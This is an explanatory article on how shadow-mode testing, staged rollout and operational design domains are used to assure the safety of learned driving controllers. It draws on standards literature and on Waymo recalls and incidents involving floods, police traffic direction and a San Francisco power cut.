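# Shadow mode, staged rollout and operating limits as safety assurance for learned controllers

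## What the three practices are and what they are meant to show

Shadow mode, staged rollout and operating limits are three ways to build confidence in software that drives a car, guides an aircraft or runs a plant. In shadow mode, also called silent testing, the new software receives live inputs and its developers record what it would have done, while a person or an established system stays in control. In a staged rollout, the operator starts small, perhaps with a few vehicles on a few streets in daylight, and expands as results come in. Operating limits are the stated places and conditions in which the operator lets the software run. Companies that run driverless taxis rely on all three, and aviation and industry have their own versions.

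A *learned controller* is control software whose decisions come at least partly from a model trained on data, not only from rules that programmers wrote by hand. A car has a learned controller if it finds pedestrians with a neural network and then brakes by hand-written rules, or if one large network turns camera images directly into steering. The three practices exist largely because developers rarely manage to prove such systems safe before use.

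### Why learned controllers resist proof

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written specification of what a component must do. Engineers then build the component and check it against the specification. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes this order of work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where trained models break the standard's assumptions, and the first to fail is that a full specification can be written. Nobody can write down in full what counts as a pedestrian, so developers train a model on labelled examples instead. Those examples cover only the cases they include, whereas a specification also covers cases nobody thought of. Partial rules, such as rejecting any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, help but do not add up to a definition.

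The number of possible inputs makes this worse. Cameras on a moving car can produce far more distinct images than any test programme could cover, and dangerous situations are rare, so the training data tends to include few of them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adds that inputs change after training, so the traffic the car meets in service may come to differ from the traffic its developers recorded. Even a good error rate on test data is an estimate from a finite sample, and Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers must assume a learned component will fail from time to time.

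Retraining can also produce a different model, even from the same data, and new data can change it further, so an earlier safety assessment may provide little evidence about the new version. An update that improves the detection of cyclists might worsen the detection of parked trucks, and nobody can tell this by inspecting the network's parameters. Engineers use the term *regression* for such a fault, which an update introduces into software that had behaved correctly before.

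Some existing software safety methods still apply to learned models. Testing a component from the outside works whether people or a training algorithm produced it, but a rule against reusing variable names is meaningless for a neural network. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports, from a review by Salay's group, that about 40% of automotive software safety methods do not apply to learned models. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) sorts the difficulties of certifying learned models into seven groups, including specifiability, robustness and verifiability. It considers models that stop learning before they enter service, which is the easier case.

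Civil aviation rules translate into a probability of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, which no affordable test programme could demonstrate. Western regulators therefore don't ask for a statistical demonstration of software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that they instead accept evidence that the developers followed demanding practices. Driverless cars face a similar demand for extreme reliability, but machine learning undermines the mature verification methods on which this approach depends.

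The remaining evidence is driving itself, and there is not enough of it. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, call it impractical to prove safety by accident-free driving, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles and developers can do only a limited amount of trial driving before mass deployment. They conclude that a developer needs some basis for confidence before it has such a record.

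### A car on its way to the freeway

Suppose a company runs driverless cars on city streets and wants to send them onto freeways. Each car has an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within an *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated places and circumstances the developers designed it for. The company has added freeways to the ODD but has no record of the system driving on them.

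Testing begins in shadow mode, in which a human drives the freeway while the ADS continuously computes what it would do but cannot steer or brake. The human here is the *trusted controller*, the person or established system that stays in charge during the test. Whenever the ADS would have acted differently by more than a set margin, such as braking a second later, the log records a *disagreement*, and engineers review the worst ones.

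In the next phase the ADS drives and the human stays in the seat as a *safety driver*, whose job is to take over when the system errs. The company then removes the safety driver. *Driverless* here means that no one on board has the job of taking over, although remote staff may still advise the car or send help. The first driverless freeway trips cover two routes between mid-morning and mid-afternoon, in dry weather. These limits set the *scope of operation*, the part of the ODD in which the operator currently lets its fleet run, which can be much smaller than the documented ODD. Later steps add evening hours, rain, more routes and more cars, each only if the previous step went well.

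How much a step can reveal depends on its *exposure*, the miles, hours or encounters over which a failure could have shown itself. Ten thousand miles in light midday traffic may include very few forced merges, so engineers worried about merging should count merges instead. Developers also give the system a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state, usually a stop, for when it cannot continue because a sensor fails or fog rolls in. This can mean pulling over to the kerb on a city street but stopping in a live lane on a freeway with no shoulder, so a fallback that worked well in the city needs to be reassessed for the freeway.

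Real operators follow roughly this ladder. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a pilot stage inside narrow boundaries, often with a safety driver or a remote human as fallback, followed by paid service over a wider area with tighter reliability targets. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, began freeway trials in 2023 with mostly its own employees as passengers, according to Reporter.gr's *Τα πρώτα ρομποτικά ταξί της Waymo στους αυτοκινητόδρομους των ΗΠΑ*. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Early-access users came first, according to Jacobs in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*. Waymo has also moved back down the ladder. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and began to reopen them in July,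 starting with Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In November, after California barred its driverless cars from freeways, it suspended freeway rides everywhere and went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

### The claims and what they take for granted

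The company hopes the silent phase will let it claim that its software would have acted acceptably had it been driving. This requires the human driver to be a fair standard of comparison, which is only roughly true. Some disagreements are the human's mistakes, and the log shows no disagreement when the software would have made the same mistake as the human.

Shadow mode is *open-loop* testing, in which the decisions under test have no effect on what happens next. Suppose a truck cuts in and the human driver brakes at once, while the ADS would have braked a second later. The human's braking opens the gap, so the log doesn't show how the ADS would have behaved in the much tighter gap it would have faced if it had been in control. A small disagreement in the log may therefore reflect a harmless difference in driving style or the start of a crash. Only *closed-loop* testing, in which the system's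 own decisions affect what it meets next, can show how it behaves in the tighter gap. Engineers can do this in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road with a safety driver.

Shadow mode also assumes that the human driver will bring the software into the same situations it would get into by itself. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, argue that data from human driving lacks the situations that people know how to avoid. In their hypothetical example, an emergency braking system handles obstacles in tight curves badly. If drivers habitually slow down for such curves, the field data will show no problem, but it will appear when an automated car takes the curves faster. Similarly, a good freeway driver drops back from a swerving trailer long before it becomes a hazard, so the system in shadow mode never encounters one at close range,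 however many miles it logs.

The value of the log also depends on how the developer uses it. Tesla has run new networks silently in its customers' cars, and *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses the results. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when a network seems to have erred, and Tesla labels those moments, retrains the network on them and runs it silently again. This is an efficient way to find training data, but it is weaker as a measure of safety because the triggers catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to write a trigger for. The paper adds that moving from silent testing to actual operation needs its own safety argument, and that Tesla had given no further information about one.

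Staged rollout supports a different kind of claim: if the system is worse than we think, the harm will stay small and we will notice the problem. The first part follows almost directly from fleet size, because ten cars can hurt fewer people than ten thousand. The second part is harder to support, because the small scale that limits harm also makes problems harder to notice. Bishop and colleagues give the American average as about one death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death.

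*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) holds that waiting for a clear trend in accidents is not enough for a technology this uncertain, and that developers must actively monitor and respond to every incident, including near misses. Near misses usually far outnumber losses, so correcting their causes can raise confidence faster than losses occur. The paper also says that developers must expect the car to be acceptably safe before the pilot starts. A staged rollout limits the harm if that expectation is wrong, but it does not justify starting without one.

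Bishop and colleagues turned the practice into a formal method they call confidence bootstrapping, in which a little confidence permits a little operation, and accident-free operation permits more. Instead of a lifetime accident rate, the developer claims something like a 90% probability that the fleet will cause no accident in the next year. The method assumes conditions that are hard to meet in freeway driving. The system must stay the same between the period that supplies the evidence and the period the claim covers, or the developer must show convincingly that its changes did not reduce safety. The mix of situations must also stay the same, so a summer of driving is poor evidence about winter. A heavy truck that repeats one task in the controlled setting of an open-cast mine is well suited to these conditions, but a passenger car whose software changes every few weeks and whose territory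 keeps growing meets them only for short periods.

Evidence partly carries over when the operating domain changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which the new domain has fewer adverse situations than the old one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. The gain is modest even though the change favours the developer, whereas a move from city streets to freeways brings higher speeds.

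*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on testing safety-critical systems, goes further in its criticism. It argues that bootstrapping on accident-free exposure alone, arguing that software is "probably perfect", and releasing software updates in phases all put other road users at undue risk. It proposes instead building up the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe for a given use, and letting that govern each expansion. The two camps are closer than they look. Bishop and colleagues' simplest formula does start from a probability that the system is free of faults, but they grant that such a probability is not generally plausible for the control functions of a driverless car. They too require evidence from simulation, laboratory work and test tracks before any driving on public roads, and differ from the talk on how far an accident-free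 record can support a safety claim after that.

An operator that imposes limits wants to claim that the controller never meets conditions it was not tested in. That claim depends heavily on how the limits are worded. Even a limit as specific as "freeways in Phoenix, in dry weather" includes freeways with lane closures, police slowing the traffic, and debris on the road. If the tests contained none of these, the car can meet something new while staying within its written limits. Someone or something must also recognise in time that the car is about to leave those limits, and a model that misreads a scene may also misread the sign that it should stop.

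Risk can vary within a single operational design domain (ODD), even well inside its limits. Popov and colleagues model a drive as movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between them, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. Their worked example shows that safety can differ between operating conditions in the same ODD. An average over the whole domain can therefore hide riskier conditions, and an operator that drives more in those conditions, for example by adding high-speed miles, changes the risk without changing the written limits.

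For these reasons, the limits have to stay open to revision in both directions. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), successful tests can extend the safe operating domain of the cooling systems at the Large Hadron Collider, and an unexpected event can shrink it by showing that an assumed boundary was incomplete. The collider's engineers can draw the first boundary from physical models and engineering requirements, but the developers of a learned controller have no comparable theory of where their network will fail, so they have to rely more on judgement.

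### Older roots

These practices predate machine learning. When companies replaced accounting or payroll software, they often practised *parallel running*. Staff fed the same transactions to the old and new systems, compared the results, and switched the old one off once the new one had matched it for long enough. Parallel running is a form of shadow mode, and it suits payroll because the hours an employee worked do not depend on which program calculates the wages. The other precursor is *envelope expansion*, from flight testing. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it may fly. Test pilots start well inside the expected range, and engineers study the data from each point before they clear the next, slightly faster or higher one.

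The same logic applies in airline service after the test flights end. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares the thousand or so flights that might precede certification with the more than 62 million that the Airbus A320 series had already made, and concedes that the test flights cannot justify confidence in safety over that many flights. When an aircraft type enters service, however, the authorities need confidence only for about the first six months and the few aircraft then flying. The record of those months supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Even so, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had passed certification, as an example of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

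## Writing down where and when the controller may operate

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written set of limits on where and when a driverless car may operate. The limits often start as a sentence, such as "city freeways by day, in good weather", which somebody has to turn into conditions that engineers can test and a computer can check. The limits of an aircraft's flight envelope, by contrast, are already numbers that a pilot can read off the instruments. The ODD was developed for road vehicles, and railways and aviation now have versions of it.

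### The definition and the attribute tree

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation used by the engineering body SAE International. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British Standards Institution (BSI), takes its definition from the 2018 edition: an ODD is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Because the definition applies to single features, a car can have one ODD for freeway driving and another for parking. The definition describes what the system is intended to do, so a developer can write an ODD before the system has driven in those conditions.

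The definition doesn't specify what to list. BSI addressed this in 2020 with a specification, PAS 1883, which later informed the international standard ISO 34503. That standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), is still in its first edition. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard and removed the superseded parts.

Both documents classify operating conditions in a hierarchy with three main categories. *Scenery* covers things that don't move, including junctions, temporary road structures, and zones such as school areas or streets where tall buildings block satellite positioning. It also covers the road, with separate entries for type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are the other traffic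 and the car itself.

Developers can choose how much detail to give, but *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) requires anyone who names an attribute high in the tree to comply with everything beneath it. Writing only "motorways" therefore claims motorways with and without active traffic management, so a vague entry commits the developer to more than a detailed one. Attributes can also depend on each other. In Khastgir's example, a car has a top speed of 70 mph on dry days and 40 mph in rain.

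The ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, and ISO uses *target operational domain* for the conditions in the place where someone wants to deploy it. The two rarely match exactly, and ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur there. Developers therefore need an objective boundary for the ODD, and the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it crosses that boundary. The fallback depends on the car detecting the crossing.

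### From a sentence to numbers

Suppose the company from the previous section, which wants to send its city cars onto freeways, starts with the description "city freeways by day, in good weather". An engineer might turn it into the limits below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Checkable limit | Where the reading comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Road types | Freeway lanes, ramps and the connectors between freeways | Map |
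| Speed limit | Up to 65 mph, with the car itself held to 55 mph in rain | Map and rain reading |
| Rain rate | No more than 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over five minutes | Weather radar and sensors on the car |
| Visibility | At least 200 metres | Roadside stations and sensors on the car |
| Hours | 07:00 to 19:00 | Clock |
| Mapped area | Inside a drawn boundary, on roads surveyed in the past 30 days | Map and its survey dates |

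Simple physics can justify some of these numbers. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second. If it takes one second to react and then slows at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 135 metres to stop, so a visibility limit of 200 metres leaves some margin. If a wet road allows only 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows to about 170 metres. Slowing to 55 mph on the wet road reduces it to about 125 metres.

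Other entries are harder to translate. A ten-minute downpour at 12 millimetres per hour, followed by fifty dry minutes, averages only 2 over the hour and would pass a check against hourly rainfall. The rain entry therefore names a five-minute average, and the revised guide, according to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, gives detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind in space and time. The clock is also a poor substitute for daylight, because 18:30 is bright in June and dark in December. If the engineer is worried about how well the cameras see, a minimum light level in lux would be a better limit.

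All of these limits belong to the ODD. The scope of operation for the company's first driverless freeway trips was much narrower.

Once the limits are numbers, software can process them. The main exchange format is OpenODD, from the standards association ASAM, and ASAM (2025) lists version 1.0.0, released in April 2025, as the current one. A developer can write the ODD as a structured text file, as a spreadsheet or in the language that ASAM uses for test scenarios, and convert between these formats. Rules include or exclude particular conditions, so a test team can automatically sort its library of scenarios into those inside, outside and on the boundary of the ODD.

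Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, show how such a file catches mistakes. They wrote an ODD based on ISO 34503 in Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed. Their template accepts lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so it would reject a typical American freeway lane of about 3.7 metres unless someone changed the range. The direction of travel has no default value, so whoever writes the file must choose right or left. A file can pass all these checks and still describe the road wrongly, because they apply only to the document.

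The format also determines whether the car may operate in conditions the author forgot. A *restrictive* definition includes only what it lists, while a *permissive* one includes everything it does not exclude. If nobody thought about tunnels, the car may enter them under a permissive ODD but not under a restrictive one. Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive form. It is the safer default, because forgetting an item reduces service instead of creating a hazard that nobody examined. But it helps only if the car or its operator recognises the tunnel as something new.

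### The objection that there are too many combinations

Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that restricting a car to a defined area does much less to make testing manageable than people tend to assume. The operational design domain (ODD) is only one of four axes that they think a developer must cover. The others are the objects and events the car must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, such as merging, and its own faults and limitations, such as mud on a sensor. They argue that the developer must either declare each combination across the four out of bounds or make sure that the car handles it.

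The freeway example shows roughly how large this task is. Suppose the boundary encloses 20 stretches of road, each with its own type and speed limit. Engineers sort rain and visibility into three bands each and divide the 12-hour day into hours. These six limits alone produce 2,160 combinations. Wind, temperature, connectivity, traffic density, the state of the lane markings and the presence of roadworks, at three levels each, raise this to about 1.6 million. Adding a modest 20 kinds of object or event, 10 manoeuvres and 10 fault states brings the total to more than 3 billion.

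Some of these combinations can't occur. For example, a car can't merge from a ramp where there is no ramp. But "a car cuts in" is counted as a single event. Splitting each event by distance, closing speed and angle, with ten steps for each, would multiply the total by a thousand, and the team would have to start again after every software change.

Koopman and Fratrik also warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. Something that happens to a private driver once in ten years would happen more than once a day in a fleet of 4,500 cars, even if each car drove no more than a private one. Their lists include funeral processions, horizontal traffic lights, and steel bridge joints that a sensor might mistake for an obstacle. They call these lists almost certainly incomplete and say that handling every item on them would still not establish safety.

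Their own paper includes one reply, which is that many vehicles with a limited ODD won't have to deal with every element. Skoglund and colleagues argue more optimistically that a well-defined ODD can substantially reduce the physical testing needed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a method for narrowing the ODD in AVSC (2020). Developers start from a fixed network of roads, describe what is on it, and only then add limits such as weather. Engineers can then list and visit the real junctions on that network, say 140 of them, instead of considering all possible junctions.

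Test designers can also avoid running every combination. A common method is to choose test runs so that every *pair* of values occurs together at least once. In the freeway example, before the events are split up, the two longest lists have 20 entries each, so the minimum is 400 runs instead of 3 billion. This method can miss a fault that occurs only when three or four conditions are present at once. Koopman and Fratrik also warn that factors a developer has addressed individually can still combine in unexpected and dangerous ways.

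A further reply is that the developer's job is to make a credible argument, and that exhaustive testing was never a realistic way to get one. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, the developer writes this argument as a safety case, and the operational design domain (ODD) limits what the case must show. The third edition came out in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and the American National Standards Institute's store still lists it as the latest. UL explains that the developer must, for instance, argue credibly that the car will detect and classify the relevant objects within the ODD, whatever sensors it uses. Each requirement comes with a list of prompts that is not meant to be complete, and design teams must add whatever else matters in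 their domain.

These replies reduce the problem, but they all depend on somebody having thought of the right attributes. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, point out that the description of the domain depends on people's understanding of what varies, and that this description then shapes data collection, testing and deployment. If whoever writes the description overlooks low winter sun, for example, the developer may collect no training images of it and plan no tests for it, so the tests will not reveal the gap in the training data.

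### Conditions and events

Narrowing a controller's operating domain works much better for conditions than for events. A *condition*, such as snow, darkness or a 65 mph limit, holds over a stretch of road or a period of time, so the operator can often check for it before a trip and not send the car. An *event* happens in a scene the car has already entered, as when a tyre comes off a lorry or a police officer steps into a junction and raises a hand. The operator cannot keep the car away from every junction where an officer might appear, because an officer might appear at any junction.

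ISO similarly distinguishes the ODD, which describes operating conditions, from a test scenario, which adds what happens within them, including events, triggers and the behaviour of other road users. An ODD document can therefore be complete under the standard without mentioning hand signals.

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, in which the car-news site AutoSpies paraphrases Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. A Reuters report in The Straits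 Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees on the central point that the car followed an officer's directions and then something obstructed the officer.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, together with another over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The remedy was a remote software update, which Waymo began sending out in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

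Nothing in these accounts suggests that the car had left its ODD. No limit on rain, speed, hours or mapped area would have kept it away from that intersection, short of closing the area altogether. Koopman and Fratrik had already listed traffic direction by civilians and police pull-overs among the human commands a car must handle, and they noted that NHTSA's 2017 list included people manually directing traffic. The failure was more specific than any entry on those lists. The car recognised the command and obeyed it, but should have kept obeying it after the officer disappeared from view. A team could test the response to a raised hand many times and still miss this failure if no test included a bus blocking the camera's view.

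No simple rule covers how a car should respond to police directions. A car that holds every stop command until the same officer cancels it will block the junction if the officer gets back into the patrol car and leaves. Hogan lists further problems in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. The person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer. A police detour might lead onto a highway where the operator has barred its cars from driving, so the car could not both obey the officer and stay within its limits. Hogan expects companies to solve such cases one at a time, recall by recall. That is probably a fair prediction, but it means accepting that some cases will first be discovered in a collision.

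Some situations can count as either conditions or events. Police usually direct traffic after a big concert, so an operator can treat the streets around the venue as a closed area that evening. Roadworks appear in the ODD tree as temporary structures, but a car whose map is a day old encounters them as an event. An operator with advance notice, from a city's permit records or a call from the police, can treat some events as conditions and exclude them. For the rest, the developer has to show that the car responds properly.

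### Narrow and wide domains

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has a narrow operating domain. According to *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024), it works only on German motorways in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on roads with at least two lanes and visible markings, and outside tunnels. These limits remove most of what makes driving hard. Motorways have no pedestrian crossings or oncoming traffic in the same lanes, and the stopping distance at 60 km/h is short. This makes the safety argument more manageable, but it also means the system is useful only in traffic jams.

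Drive Pilot is also a Level 3 system on SAE's scale, so a human driver must take over when prompted. Heavy rain, thick fog and construction sites all trigger a prompt. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its developer must give it a way to handle the same construction site or stop safely. Drive Pilot's narrow domain is easy to defend partly because a driver can take over, and a developer who copied its limits for a driverless car could not use that part of the argument.

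A wide domain makes the service worth having, because passengers want a taxi that runs at night, in the rain and to the airport. But each addition multiplies the work. In the freeway example, extending the hours from 12 to 24 doubles the number of combinations. ISO describes the ODD for Level 5 as unlimited, so the developer cannot exclude any conditions.

Narrow limits can also mean that the car reaches them more often. A car restricted to dry roads reaches its limits in every passing shower, including light rain that a less restricted car could drive through. Each time, it has to detect the change and then hand over control or find somewhere to stop, often in worsening weather and with traffic around it. A developer who tightens the limits to make driving inside them easier to defend may therefore need stronger evidence that the car can leave them safely.

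## Keeping the controller inside its limits

An operator enforces its written limits partly from the office, where staff and software decide which roads the car may use, which trips it takes, and whether the fleet goes out in bad weather. On the road, the car has to detect that it is close to a limit and then either hand over to a person or stop. Each of these controls depends on having certain information in advance and fails in a different way when that information is missing or late.

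### Maps, routes and dispatch

A map boundary is the simplest control. The route planner uses only roads the operator has approved, so it can't plan a trip on any others. The operator has to know beforehand which roads are acceptable, and the car has to be able to locate itself. Neither requires judging a live scene, so the control is dependable for fixed hazards, such as a tunnel or a steep hill. It fails for roadworks newer than the map. NHTSA's (2026) recall report on closed freeway lanes lists failure to recognise a construction zone among the possible causes.

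A city can also ask for a temporary boundary, or *geofence*, around a fire or a crash. This works only if the request reaches the cars within minutes. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that city officials have complained that Waymo responds slowly and unreliably to emergency services and other city staff, in one case taking almost an hour.

Routing and dispatch rules have to account for conditions at the end of a trip as well as at the start. The freeway service in the earlier example is allowed to run until 19:00. A car that leaves at 18:40 on a half-hour trip will break that limit, probably in the middle of the freeway. The dispatcher therefore needs a cut-off of 18:30 for such trips, or earlier if traffic is heavy. The cut-off fails when a trip takes longer than predicted, which is most likely after a crash or in a storm, when the operator most wants its cars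 off the road.

### Weather holds

In a weather hold, the operator stops sending cars out in a city, or part of one, until conditions improve. The operator needs enough warning for cars already out to finish their trips and park. Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo paused service across the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

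An official warning is a convenient trigger because the operator doesn't have to make its own forecast, but it covers a wide area, and the danger may be a single dip in one road. Rain is also only a rough guide to standing water, because a low road can flood with rain that fell some distance away and stay flooded after the sky clears. The freeway example had a limit on rainfall but none on water lying on the road, so a car could meet every entry in that table and still drive into a flood. The car then has to rely on its own sensors to avoid the water.

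### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The area had two flash flood warnings that day, and the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, making it the airport's third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city earlier that month.

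The detection worked, at least in part, but the response failed. The filing describes the defect as specific to faster roads, where the car "may slow but not stop". Slowing down is sensible on a wet road or in a puddle a few centimetres deep, but it does not help in water that can float a car. To choose between slowing and stopping, the software needs to know how deep the water is, and a camera mostly captures the surface. At 40 mph a car needs about 70 metres to stop on a wet road, under the same assumptions as the earlier freeway example, so the software has to judge the depth from at least that far away.

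A stricter rule has drawbacks too. Earlier Waymo cars sometimes stopped in traffic over small puddles, and SFist guesses, plausibly, that the slow-but-continue behaviour was an over-correction. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May, after the San Antonio flood, a Waymo stalled at water on an Austin road while witnesses saw human drivers in the next lane pass through without difficulty.

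Waymo's immediate remedy changed where and when its cars could drive but left this judgement alone. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo defined the defective product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". The filing therefore treats the operating limits as part of the product and a change to them as an interim repair. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still listed the final remedy as under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

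Tightening the limits was quick and reduced the number of cars that would meet deep water, but it made safety depend more on weather forecasts and less on the cars' sensors. On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta dropped rain so quickly that a Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, the company told TechCrunch, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Stop Diving Into Floods*. AccuWeather reports that a journalist's Waymo drove through flooded streets several times that day before leaving her stranded. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and the Texas cities where it operated, and AccuWeather also lists Nashville.

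A forecast doesn't guarantee that cars will stay out of trouble in a flood either. Waymo had watched the weather for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a spokesperson said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). It suspended service only after 11 a.m., and the mayor counted at least five cars stranded in flooded streets. One car stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have, but it was in one of the few lanes still passable. Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get around it, according to reports collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service at 4 a.m. the following Monday, before the flooding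 expected from more storms.

Pausing service before a storm is safer, but if the storm turns out to be mild, the company loses a day's fares and its riders lose their trips. An operator that waits until flooding begins completes some of those trips, but its cars then have to drive back through floodwater.

### Stopping, and who helps afterwards

A driverless car that reaches a limit has to enter its minimal risk condition, usually a stop. It needs a place to stop that is safer than carrying on, and enough warning to get there. When the Oak Street car stopped in the November flood, it made the road more dangerous for everyone else.

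In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote advice, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system depends on a person to take over, rather than Level 4. The level matters because an operator's safety argument for a driverless car depends on the car being able to operate safely without a person taking over.

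Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, the car automatically contacts a remote operations team, whose members advise it without taking control. This arrangement is reasonable if one car in a few hundred needs help at any moment, because someone answers and traffic flows around the car while it waits.

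### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Dark traffic lights were within Waymo's ODD. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and it waited at the intersection until someone replied. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

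Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless-taxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon but caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

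During those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Press and city accounts have sometimes misreported this as 1,500 or 1,600 stalled cars, but there were only 829 cars in the area. Not all the stops were due to dark signals, because the commission's definition also includes cars held up by congestion or a difficult merge. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

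Waymo concluded that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking, which is hard to accept given the city's evidence. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, and at least three that obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026 Waymo apologised, but it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

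A help desk with enough staff to handle cars that need help separately can be overwhelmed when the whole fleet needs it at once. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose 800 cars each send one request every four hours, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough to occupy three or four people. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, a team of ten will face more than ten requests at once less than 0.1% of the time.

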